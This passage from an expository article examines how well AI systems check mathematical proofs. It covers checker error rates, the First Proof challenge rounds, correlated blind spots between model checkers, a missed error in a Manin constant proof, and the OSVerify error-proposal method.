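proofs for each valid one. Take 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are valid, and a checker with both error rates at 10%. It accepts 45 valid proofs and 95 invalid ones. The expert reads 140 proofs, or about 3.1 for each valid one, and two-thirds of them are wrong, although the checker judges 90% of proofs correctly.

The next table shows how many proofs an expert reads for each valid proof with this checker, with a much stricter one, and with no checker.

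| Share of candidates that are valid | No checker | Both error rates 10% | False acceptance 1%, false rejection 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 20 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 100 | 12 | 3.0 |

The stricter checker gives the expert less to read but rejects half of the valid proofs. If 50 of 1,000 proofs are valid, it passes about 35 to the expert, including 25 valid ones, while the other checker passes about 140, including 45 valid ones. The stricter checker may still be the better choice if experts are scarce and the model can easily try again.

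Aletheia's experts read 3.2 candidates for each technically correct one, about 15 for each one that answered the intended question, and 50 for each new result. The formula covers only the first figure, because a better proof checker would not have removed answers to misread questions or results that were already known.

The checker still appears to have removed most of the bad candidates. The team did not grade attempts at the 488 problems for which Aletheia put forward no solution, and the estimates here leave out 12 ambiguous cases. If none of the ungraded attempts was valid, Aletheia had no valid solution to 625 problems and passed a flawed one for 137 of them, or 22%. If the checker instead wrongly rejected as many valid solutions as it passed, the figure would be 24%. Either way, it held back more than three-quarters of the failures. If it rejected no valid attempts, experts without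 a checker would have needed to read about 11 attempts for each technically correct one, rather than 3.2.

This 22% is a rate per problem, and the checker's error rate on a single reading may be lower. A system that revises until its checker accepts a proof gives the checker several chances to accept a flawed one. If the checker passes each flawed version with probability 2.5%, independently of the others, the probability that it passes at least one of ten is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Revision also produces valid proofs, but a system that uses it needs a considerably stricter checker than one that makes a single attempt.

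### First Proof

Many "open" Erdős problems were merely obscure, so they make a poor test of research ability. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions that had come up in their own work. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that they had already answered each question with a proof of about five pages or less, but had never published the proof or discussed it in public. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released the key on 13 February.

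An answer key existed, but it was of limited use for marking because a valid proof can take a different route from the authors' own or use another counterexample. An expert still had to read each proof. The organisers set no formal marking scheme for this first round. Scientific American reported that in the organisers' own trial runs, publicly available models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for Problems 9 and 10 were correct.

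OpenAI ran an unreleased model and posted attempts at all ten First Proof problems. According to The Sociable, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that expert feedback suggested at least six attempts (Problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) were likely to be correct. By 20 February the company had withdrawn its claim for Problem 2, a question in representation theory. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) attributes the change to First Proof's official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. The model had accepted a wrong proof, and people at OpenAI had also thought it was probably right. Employees had also suggested strategies for the model to retry, asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented, and chosen the best of several attempts at some problems.

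Google DeepMind ran two versions of Aletheia with different base models and no human help. For *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026), at least two academic mathematicians assessed the solutions to each problem. The table compares their verdicts with OpenAI's assessment of its own attempts on 20 February. A dash means OpenAI did not list its attempt as probably correct.

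| Problem | OpenAI's model | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | no answer | no answer |
| 2 | wrong, after first being thought correct | correct | correct |
| 3 | – | no answer | no answer |
| 4 | probably correct | no answer | no answer |
| 5 | probably correct | correct | misread the question |
| 6 | probably correct | no answer | no answer |
| 7 | – | critically flawed | correct |
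| 8 | – | inadequate | correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | probably correct | correct | correct |
| 10 | probably correct | correct | correct |

By these assessments, OpenAI's model solved five problems. Version A of Aletheia solved four and version B solved five. Together they solved six, with people picking the better solution where the two differed.

Aletheia's flawed proof for Problem 7 had passed two checks. The problem asks whether a certain kind of group containing an element of order two can be the fundamental group of a closed manifold whose universal cover has the same rational homology as a point. The proof relied on the claim that a manifold has an even Euler characteristic if it has a symmetry of order two that moves every point. This is true for a shape made of finitely many cells, because the Euler characteristic is the number of even-dimensional cells minus the number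 of odd-dimensional ones, and the symmetry sorts the cells into pairs.

The argument fails when there are infinitely many cells. The infinite-dimensional sphere has two cells in every dimension, so the count becomes 2 − 2 + 2 − 2 + … and has no value. Homology still gives the sphere an Euler characteristic of 1, even though swapping opposite points moves every point. This sphere isn't one of the manifolds in Problem 7, but it illustrates why the proof needed a finiteness condition. First Proof's official commentary on the problem warns against this fallacy.

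After Aletheia's own checker had passed the proof, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Deep Think to review it line by line, as if for a leading journal. The model judged it "fixable", a verdict reserved for proofs with a sound core approach, and revised it, but the experts still found it critically flawed. The extra review did stop one candidate, version B's answer to Problem 3. Problem 7 also took about ten times as much computation as any earlier one, partly because the candidates needed more rounds to satisfy Aletheia's checker. Long revision gives errors more chances to get past the checker, and here it produced one valid proof and one invalid one.

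Problem 8 divided people instead. Three specialists had accepted version B's proof before the deadline. When a mathematician at Google expressed doubts, the team asked for more opinions and ended up with five in favour and two against. None of the seven pointed to an error. They disagreed about whether the vague parts, especially a step that extends a smoothing from a surface's corners along its edges, needed more detail than a journal would demand in minor revisions. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, has since tested checkers on a selection of First Proof solutions with less disputed verdicts.

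### Whether the checker had improved

Nine of the 12 candidates (75%) from the two Aletheias were acceptable, compared with 31.5% technically correct in December. Feng and colleagues call this a promising increase in accuracy and note that both the base models and the surrounding system had improved. The base-rate formula suggests that accuracy could have risen without a better checker, because if more of the candidates are valid to begin with, more of the accepted ones will be too.

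The two versions made 20 attempts, nine of which led to an acceptable solution. In three of the other 11, or 27%, the system put forward a bad candidate, about the same as the estimated 22% in December. If we count the misread Problem 5 as technically correct, as the December graders would have done if its proof had been sound, the figure becomes two in ten. A better prover working on problems known to have short solutions could therefore explain the results without any improvement in checking. But 11 failures are too few to rule out an improvement. Even if the true rate had halved to 11%, there would be about a one in nine chance of seeing three or more bad candidates.

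### Later rounds and newer models

For the second round, in May and June 2026, the organisers ran the systems themselves, which excluded human help. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes four systems, ten new problems and 39 submissions. Two or three expert referees reviewed each submission. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. When a proof had a gap, the referees considered whether they would trust another specialist to repair it without seeing the repaired proof. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. According to Scientific American, the best system solved six or seven, depending on how borderline proofs are counted.

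The referees repeatedly saw proofs that covered routine steps in meticulous detail but skipped over the hardest ones. Some replaced a key step with "standard arguments" or cited a paper that did not contain the result. To fill those gaps, the checker has to solve most of the original problem.

One submission on Problem 3, a question about when a weighted sum of random yes-or-no variables reaches its mean, relied on a lemma attributed to the literature. The referees could not find the lemma in the cited source and constructed a counterexample to it. Another system tried to prove that the answer to Problem 1 was no, when it is yes. The referees knew the right answer, but a checker working on a truly open problem would not.

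In the third round, in October, a wrong answer could earn a negative score. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, gave 0 for a missing answer, and counted a submission as correct if it scored at least 0.5. If every proof were either right and scored 1 or wrong and scored −1, submitting a proof would raise a system's expected score only if the proof were more likely to be right than wrong. The base models in the table come from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

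| System | Base models | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and models from three companies in all | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | itself | 7 of 10 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10, with 5 left unanswered |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 |

First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June, at a lower cost, and that every problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run, while GPT-6 Astra alone cost $36. ProofCouncil's lead may come from better checking, more attempts or the other models it consulted, and the totals don't show which. Extra machinery doesn't guarantee success either, since MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra and solved three fewer problems than that model did on its own.

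The evidence about holding back wrong answers is weaker. Siege answered only five of the ten problems and got three right, a smaller share than GPT-6 Astra achieved while answering all ten. Leaving the other five unanswered may still have spared it several negative scores. Every submission from Humanize contained major errors, despite the penalty. If a prover finds no valid proofs, a checker can help only by stopping it from submitting flawed ones, and Humanize submitted them anyway.

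There are signs of progress outside First Proof. Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawals and 14 repairs in the first four days after OpenAI released its 372 results in October. That is a far lower rate of known errors than Aletheia's 137 in 200, but four days is not long enough for experts to read all the results.

How much checking a stronger prover needs also depends on the problems it is given. First Proof's questions all had short solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems for their difficulty and interest and gave five models up to $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, which probably lowered the scores but meant that no expert had to search an accepted proof for errors. If 3% of a model's prose proofs of such problems were valid, and a checker misjudged 10% of valid proofs and 10%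 of invalid ones, an expert would have to read between four and five accepted proofs for each valid one.

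## Checkers that miss the same errors as the author

A model that checks a proof a second time may catch an error it missed the first time, depending on why it missed it. It may well notice a wrong sign that it had overlooked. But if it has learned a false version of a theorem, it may use that version when writing a proof and again whenever it checks one. An error that a checker misses for the same reason the prover made it is a shared blind spot.

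### How much repetition helps

Suppose that a share b of errors is invisible to every run of a checker, and that each run independently misses any other error with probability m. The probability that all of k runs miss an error is then

b + (1 − b)mᵏ.

With b = 5% and m = 30%, a single run misses 33.5% of errors. The last column of the table shows what would happen if no errors were invisible and each run had a 33.5% chance of missing any given error.

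| Runs | Errors missed if 5% are invisible | Errors missed if none are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 11.2% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.002% |

After five runs, almost all the remaining errors are invisible ones, so another five runs barely lower the miss rate. A developer who tested only one and two runs would have little reason to expect this, because 13.6% is close to 11.2% and the correlation between the two runs' misses is only about 0.1. Measuring b requires proofs whose errors are already known, because errors that every run misses never appear in the checker's reports.

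Real errors vary in how likely a checker is to miss them, rather than falling neatly into two kinds. If a single run misses error i with probability mᵢ, the miss rate after k independent runs is the average of mᵢᵏ over all errors. This average falls slowly as k grows if some of the mᵢ are close to 1. For example, an error that a single run misses 99% of the time still has a 53% chance of being missed by all of 64 runs.

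Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) observed such a plateau on proofs in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They had two fairly weak OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini, judge each solution up to 64 times, and rejected a solution if the share of negative verdicts reached a threshold. For a given limit on false rejections, most of the gain came within the first few dozen judgments. On attempts at First Proof problems, with 16 judgments each and at most 5% false rejections, gpt-oss-120b caught 35.9% of the invalid solutions and GPT-5 mini caught 42.6%. More judgments give a better estimate of how often the model marks a solution wrong, but they can't separate a flawed solution from a valid one if the model marks both wrong equally often.

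Rejecting a solution after a single objection, as the formula assumes, would catch more errors. But the formula leaves out false rejections, which also become more likely with more judgments. With 16 judgments per solution, this rule rejected more than 10% of the valid solutions to both the First Proof problems and a set of Putnam problems, whichever model did the judging.

### Solving problems and checking answers

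If a model's mistakes come from gaps in its knowledge, a better problem solver should also be a better checker. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Variation in Verification*, using 14 open models and GPT-4o on 12 benchmarks. The benchmarks included 2,347 mathematics problems and questions about general knowledge and reasoning. Every model wrote 64 answers to each problem. Every model then judged a sample of eight answers from each of the 15 models, without seeing the reference answer. Half the sampled answers were correct where possible. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

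Checkers accepted correct answers more often on easy problems, but difficulty had no predictable effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. They rejected wrong answers from strong models substantially less often than wrong answers from weak models, presumably because the mistakes that strong models still make are mostly subtle.

Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking answers, but the relation changed with difficulty. It was roughly linear on medium-difficulty problems. On easy problems, extra solving ability made little difference to checking, and on hard ones the relation was "threshold-limited" rather than a steady rise. When strong models had written the answers to very easy or very hard problems, neither GPT-4o nor the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B helped much as a checker, so GPT-4o was hardly more useful than Qwen2.5-7B.

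These results carry over to proofs only in part. Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the reference, even if the reasoning was bad. A checker could therefore solve the problem itself and compare answers, so checking ability would depend more on solving ability than it does for proofs. The models are also several generations old. The main comparisons average over many pairs of models, so they don't isolate how well a model checks its own work.

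The Open Proof Corpus tests this more directly on proofs. Four models judged their own and one another's proofs, and three of them were least accurate on their own. This suggests that models have particular trouble with their own errors, because if one model's proofs were simply harder to judge, all four models should have done worst on those. The evidence is not conclusive. If each model's worst result fell on one of the four sets of proofs at random, at least three models would do worst on their own about one time in twenty. Gehrunger suspects that a model misses more mistakes in papers that AI helped to write, and a similar weakness could explain this.

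### How often different models make the same mistake

Using a different model as the checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the model that wrote the proof. Most measurements of how often models share mistakes come from questions with short answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that this happens more with more accurate models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 have no publicly stated connection, yet they gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

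*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also reports that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but the vote gave no way to tell which one was right.

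The value of a panel can be expressed as a number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families (a family is a developer's line of related models) had φ = 0.391, which gives 2.2 effective votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would provide only 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The task was to judge how one sentence bears on another, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

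In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems with known answers. That is 5.2%, compared with about 2% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Chen also proves that these correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails together. Similarly, in the table of repeated runs, a correlation of only 0.1 is compatible with a floor that no number of runs can lower. The 5.2% is a share of all problems, not of errors, so it isn't an estimate of b. It also rests on only 17 problems, and a wrong answer key would look the same as a problem that every model failed.

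For checkers, the important question is how often two of them accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each checker's rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate second checker can therefore help more than a more independent one.

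*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applied this formula to 15 open models that judged fixed claims, using two methods to read their verdicts from their internal activations. With the first method, the average correlation was lower for pairs from different families than for pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With the second, the correlation was again lower for pairs from different families (0.35 against 0.42), but the share was slightly higher (8.9% against 8.4%). The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered a great deal, but family was a poor guide to which models to pair. The claims were short statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", whereas a long proof gives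 models many more ways to differ.

### Three checkers on an open problem

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) reports disagreements between models over claimed proofs. Its system worked on an open problem in coding theory. Alice wants to send Bob a message by exchanging bits with him while an adversary erases some of them. The problem is to find the largest fraction of the bits that the adversary can erase while Bob can still recover the message. Earlier work had placed this fraction between 3/5 and 2/3.

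The researchers ran the system three times, with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 in turn as the prover. Whenever the prover claimed a complete proof, all three models checked it, and the system accepted it only if all three approved. Twelve proofs reached this stage. Gemini approved three that GPT-5.4 rejected, calling one "mathematically rigorous, complete". Those three proofs all gave the answer 2/3. Neither of the other checkers approved any proof. A system that relied on Gemini alone would have announced a solution three times.

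Xu and colleagues don't say which model wrote the three disputed proofs, but ten of the 12 proofs came from the run with Gemini as prover, two from the run with Claude and none from the run with GPT-5.4. Gemini must therefore have written at least one of the three proofs it approved, and it may have written all of them. But it did catch some of its own errors. It rejected at least seven of its ten proofs, and in one that put the answer at 3/5, it identified fatal flaws in the argument for the upper bound.

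The study is too small to measure how much a second model adds. In ten of the 12 checks, the Claude checker returned an unreadable response or an error, which the system counted as a rejection, so approval was impossible and there were effectively only two checkers. No expert has ruled on the three disputed proofs, so it isn't certain that GPT-5.4 was right to reject them. The researchers also did not test whether Gemini would have rejected them on a second reading.

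### The Manin constant

In October 2026, checkers from two companies missed an error in a research proof. The proof concerned elliptic curves, which are given by certain cubic equations, such as y² = x³ − x. Every elliptic curve with rational coefficients has a map onto it from another kind of curve, called a modular curve. Each of the two curves has a natural differential, an expression that can be integrated along the curve, and the Manin constant is the ratio between these differentials. Yuri Manin conjectured more than 50 years ago that this constant is always 1 or −1 for the most natural choice of elliptic curve and map.

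Chi, Liu and Nie (2026), in *On The Manin Constant*, prove the conjecture and describe how they used AI. On 3 October, Ping Nie's AI agents claimed to have solved it, but the three of them found that the agents had proved only a weaker statement, that the constant divides the degree of the map. Later attempts produced a full proof. Agents running on GPT-6 Astra wrote the version that became the basis of the paper, and Zhuoni Chi ran 12 independent checks of it with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. None of the 12 reported a mistake. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also lists Claude Fable 5.1 among the checkers.

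According to Nie and colleagues, human readers had missed the error too. Shurui Liu then used GPT-5.6 Sol to check the text with OSVerify, a procedure in which one agent proposes errors and another confirms them. This check found a false claim and suggested repairs in the three places the claim affected.

The draft stated that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the p-adic numbers, a number system that extends the rationals and is useful for studying divisibility by a prime p. But such a curve can have coefficients that are not rational, and then the series need not have rational coefficients either. The mistake is easy to miss because the curves in the conjecture do have rational coefficients. The theorem still held after the mistake was corrected.

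The repeated-check formula shows how little 12 clean reports may be worth. Suppose a draft has an even chance of containing an error, and checkers never object to a correct draft. If each check independently misses 33.5% of errors, 12 clean reports reduce the chance of an error to about two in a million. If every check misses the same 5% of errors, the chance is still 4.8% after 12 clean reports, barely lower than the 5.0% after five.

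Some of the 12 checks used the model that had written the draft, but others used a model from a different company, so changing the model was not enough. GPT-5.6 Sol is an older model from the same company as the author model. This suggests that the procedure made the difference, though confirming it would have required an ordinary check by GPT-5.6 Sol. Liu also helped develop OSVerify, so the comparison isn't independent.

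*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a more serious error in a proof of Joel Kamnitzer's conjecture that two ways of constructing a basis give the same result. GPT-6 Pro wrote the proof and repaired an error that OSVerify had found. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof. ChatGPT and Codex both ran on models from OpenAI, the company that made GPT-6 Pro.

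Both cases were discovered because a later check found the error, so they show that a checker can miss the same errors as the author in research proofs, but not how often this happens. Estimating the rate would require a set of manuscripts chosen before anyone knew which reviews had failed.

Models can also catch people's errors. *Invariant Primes in Lubin-Tate Space and Hovey-Strickland at Every Height* (2026) describes ChatGPT's review of a mathematician's proof. ChatGPT found a problem in a step from infinitely many coordinates to finite approximations and suggested the repair that the mathematician adopted. A model may be more useful for checking a person's proof than its own because models and people make different mistakes, but one success is weak evidence for this.

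### Changing the model, the context or the instructions

The case for using a different model is plausible, but the evidence from proofs is mixed. The support comes mainly from the Open Proof Corpus and GPT-5.4's three unconfirmed rejections, while models from both companies missed the Manin error. A checker from the same company can also be useful. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model defended an answer to a science question while another challenged its weakest points. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini separated right answers from wrong ones most clearly. When GPT-5.4 mini accepted an answer that GPT-5.4 had never revised, the answer was right 97.6% of the time, compared with about 63% for the remaining questions. On a much harder exam, this separation disappeared or reversed for some weaker pairs. The tests used questions with known answers, not mathematical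 proofs.

Sedoc and colleagues took the idea from interactive proofs in complexity theory, where a checker questions a prover over several rounds. If a false claim survives each round with probability at most q < 1, it survives T rounds with probability at most qᵀ. This guarantee fails when the checker and prover miss the same error, because the checker either never asks the question that would expose it or always accepts the wrong answer.

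A checker with a fresh context sees the proof but not the conversation in which a model wrote it, so it can't simply continue the author's line of argument. DeepSeek's experience offers some evidence that this helps. The company's prover tended to declare its own proof correct within the same response, even when a separate checker easily found flaws. But DeepSeek had trained that checker for the job, so the fresh context may not explain the difference. A fresh context also doesn't change what the model has learned, so a model that has learned a theorem wrongly will still have it wrong in a new session.

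Systems that keep a shared memory can also carry errors from one session to the next. The coding-theory system's library stored useful statements from both proofs and reviews, and 24 of its 93 lemmas came from reviews of rejected proofs. In one of the lemmas, a certain equation gives p = 3/7 and hence a cost of 3/7. A reviewer may make such a statement only to refute the argument that led to the equation, but the library stored it without that context. Of the 1,469 answers provers received from the library, 174 included at least one of these 24 lemmas. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this led to worse proofs. Even a checker with a fresh context would lose some independence if it consulted the same library.

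The approach tested most directly on proofs is telling a model to look for errors. In experiments by Mahdavi and colleagues, stricter instructions made a model much better at screening competition proofs, but on problems with known answers they mostly made it reject more solutions, both correct and incorrect. A model that has to find an error can object to a correct step, so rejecting every proof it objects to discards some good ones.

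Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, avoids this problem by using models' objections only as leads. *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (Idrissi, 2026) describes the routine: Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically. The objections often save time, but Idrissi doesn't treat agreement between the models as independent confirmation, because their errors are correlated. The most worrying mistakes are an extra assumption that slips in or a theorem applied where its conditions fail. An AI can surround such a mistake with a lot of sensible mathematics, and in Idrissi's experience, finding it takes real expertise.

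## Finding an error and confirming one

One of the competition proofs in *Hard2Verify* is about a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. A model wrote the proof, which includes the false claim that every cut runs all the way across the large rectangle, so the pieces form parallel strips. The experts who marked the proof step by step accepted this claim. A square divided into a top half and two small squares below it is a counterexample. The vertical cut stops at the center of the large square, which is a corner of both small squares but only the midpoint of the upper rectangle's bottom side. No three pieces therefore share a corner, even though the pieces aren't parallel strips.

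Nie and colleagues found this error when they re-examined the benchmark's labels. Experts had missed it, although anyone can confirm it in a minute with a sketch. Several research groups have built checkers that divide checking into smaller tasks.

### How OSVerify divides the work

Nie and colleagues designed OSVerify, the procedure that caught the error in the Manin constant draft, around the hypothesis that a model can judge a named error more easily than it can find one. They point to earlier evidence that language models often fail to locate a mistake in their reasoning but can correct it once someone tells them where it is. OSVerify gives a model two roles. As the proposer, it looks for possible errors, and as the validator, it judges them:

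1. The model splits the solution into two consecutive parts, choosing the boundary itself, and then splits each part again unless it is already simple enough. This gives up to seven overlapping texts: the whole solution, two parts and four smaller parts.
2. The proposer examines each text with the problem and the full solution in view. For every possible error, it states the claim in question, what is wrong with it and how this would damage the proof.
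3. The validator receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error. It classifies the error as unreal, minor or substantial, where a substantial error is a real one that invalidates the solution.
4. The validator repeats this judgment 16 times for each proposed error. The solution's score is the largest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one error receives. OSVerify rejects the solution if this score reaches a chosen threshold.

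Reading at several levels helps because a flaw in the overall plan may be visible only in the whole solution, while a wrong inequality is easier to notice in a short passage. Taking the largest share makes sense because one fatal error is enough to invalidate a proof. DeepSeekMath-V2's second checker also looks for invented faults, but it rates a whole analysis, whereas OSVerify's validator judges only one objection.

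The instructions tell the validator that a false rejection is worse than a missed error. The validator must restate the exact claim being disputed and, if the objection is a counterexample, check that the counterexample meets all the claim's conditions.

### Ranking flawed proofs below sound ones

To compare the two kinds of judgment, Nie and colleagues used the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve shows the share of flawed items a checker rejects against the share of sound items it rejects, as the threshold for rejection changes. The area under it equals

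P(a flawed item scores higher than a sound one) + ½ P(they tie),

where a higher score means stronger grounds for rejection, and the two items are chosen at random. A checker that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that always ranks flawed items above sound ones has an AUROC of 1.

In *SnapJudge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, a fairly strong model, read 30 proofs from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and scored the severity of their problems from 0 to 10. Reviewers had pointed out a flaw in 17 of the proofs and described the other 13 as correct. Pairing each flawed proof with each correct one gives 221 pairs, and the flawed proof got the higher score in 81% of them, so the AUROC is 0.81. A threshold of 5 would reject 12 of the 17 flawed proofs and two of the 13 correct ones.

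On solutions to First Proof problems, gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging proposed errors, with 15 judgments per item in both cases. This is the most direct evidence so far that a model can be much better at confirming an error than at judging a whole proof.

The size of the gap is less certain because the two figures use different standards of correctness. People labelled whole solutions as valid or invalid, but GPT-6 Astra decided which proposed errors were substantial. Both models come from OpenAI, and any mistakes they share would raise the 0.90. The proposer may also have made the second task easier by suggesting some errors that clearly weren't real. Errors it failed to propose don't lower the 0.90.

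### How many invalid proofs OSVerify rejects

The table gives the share of invalid solutions a checker removes while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones, which is the more useful figure for an expert with limited time. "Voting" means judging the whole solution 16 times and rejecting it if enough verdicts are negative.

| Solutions | Model | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
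| Putnam (50 valid, 58 invalid) | gpt-oss-120b | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 58.1% | 82.9% | – |
| Hard2Verify (37 valid, 163 invalid) | gpt-oss-120b | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 82.9% | 85.7% | – |
| First Proof (35 valid, 59 invalid) | gpt-oss-120b | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 42.6% | 60.0% | – |

The trained validator learned from 1,687 proposed errors in competition proofs, earning a reward whenever its verdict matched the label. On the First Proof solutions, training raised the share from 58.0% to 62.3%, a difference of two or three solutions out of 59.

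OSVerify uses more computation than a single reading, but its advantage remains when voting uses about as much. With about 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per Putnam solution, voting rejected 41.4% of the invalid solutions, OSVerify rejected 86.2%, and OSVerify with the trained validator rejected 94.8%.

Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used to measure the results, which makes every method look better than it would in practice. On the First Proof set, a 5% limit allows only one false rejection among 35 valid solutions. Even with a threshold chosen in advance, a checker that rejects 13% of valid solutions on average would stay within that limit about one time in twenty.

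For the Putnam problems, they also set the threshold using 100 other valid solutions. With a 5% target, OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and two of the 50 valid ones, while voting rejected none. With a 10% target, OSVerify rejected 47 invalid solutions and voting rejected 17. So OSVerify's advantage on competition problems doesn't depend on choosing the threshold afterwards. They did not run this test on the First Proof solutions, where it matters more.

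They also chose weak models, to imitate a checker that can't reliably solve the problems it checks. A stronger model would probably reject more of these invalid solutions, though stronger provers also tend to make subtler errors.

### Which part limits the checker

Suppose the proposer names a fatal error in a share c of invalid proofs, and the validator confirms such an error with probability v. The checker then rejects a share cv of invalid proofs, not counting those it rejects for a mistaken reason. If c is 65% and v is 90%, the checker rejects 58.5%. A perfect validator would raise this only to 65%, while a perfect proposer would raise it to 90%.

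The *Hard2Verify* results fit this pattern. GPT-5 mini rejected 85.7% of the invalid solutions whether the limit on false rejections was 0%, 5% or 10%. Training gpt-oss-120b's validator didn't help either. Nie and colleagues conclude that the validator was already confirming nearly everything useful that the proposer found. When they replaced the proposer with another group's method for finding errors, gpt-oss-120b rejected 94.4% of the invalid solutions at the 5% limit, up from 84.7%, so about 9 invalid solutions passed instead of about 25.

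On the Putnam solutions, gpt-oss-120b had more trouble confirming errors than finding them. When a trained validator replaced the untrained one and judged the same proposed errors, the share of invalid solutions rejected rose from 70.4% to 89.6%. When Nie and colleagues allowed no false rejections, OSVerify rejected 85.8% of the invalid solutions with the trained validator and none with the untrained one. This implies that the untrained validator had unanimously endorsed a false objection to at least one valid solution. A weak model may therefore need training before it can reliably judge even an error that has been proposed to it.

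More than a third of the invalid First Proof solutions passed even with the trained validator, and loosening the limit from 5% to 10% raised the rejection rate only from 62.3% to 62.7%. The proposer probably missed many of the errors, but the validator's instructions may also be responsible. For these problems, the validator is supposed to accept an expert's outline of a proof and to treat a gap as minor, even if the missing lemma is hard, as long as the solution gives a coherent route to the claim and nobody has shown that the route fails. A proof that skips the hardest step could therefore pass, and First Proof's referees often complained of such submissions.

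### Errors in 11 OpenAI preprints

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a claimed solution to a central problem in some area of mathematics. In all 11, it found nontrivial mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and human experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions still held after revision.

The result is strong evidence that the company's checks had not certified these papers. A lemma can be false as stated even if the main theorem is true, and another mathematician who relies on the lemma may then reach a false conclusion. The review is weaker evidence about how well OSVerify works, because nobody knows how many errors it missed, and Nie and colleagues don't report how many of its objections the experts dismissed. They also did not test whether the same models would have found these mistakes in an ordinary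 reading.

A smaller study, *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), does report the false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Opus reviewed AI-written proofs and flagged 29 errors, and two of the study's authors examined each one and confirmed 26. Opus raised the other three objections because it had compared the proofs with a longer published proof and wrongly concluded that they were missing a case that appeared only there.

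Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify inside a system that tries to prove open conjectures. The system produced proofs of three previously open statements in relative Langlands duality, a research programme that connects number theory with ideas from physics. OSVerify passed the final proofs, and experts then confirmed them. But three successes, selected after the fact, are little evidence of how often a proof that passes is wrong.

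### Reading a proof in smaller pieces

OSVerify's decomposition builds on Huang, Tang and colleagues' *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (2025), in which a model first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. The procedure rejects the proof as soon as a check finds a serious error. With three levels, it needs at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, and an obviously bad proof fails the first one.

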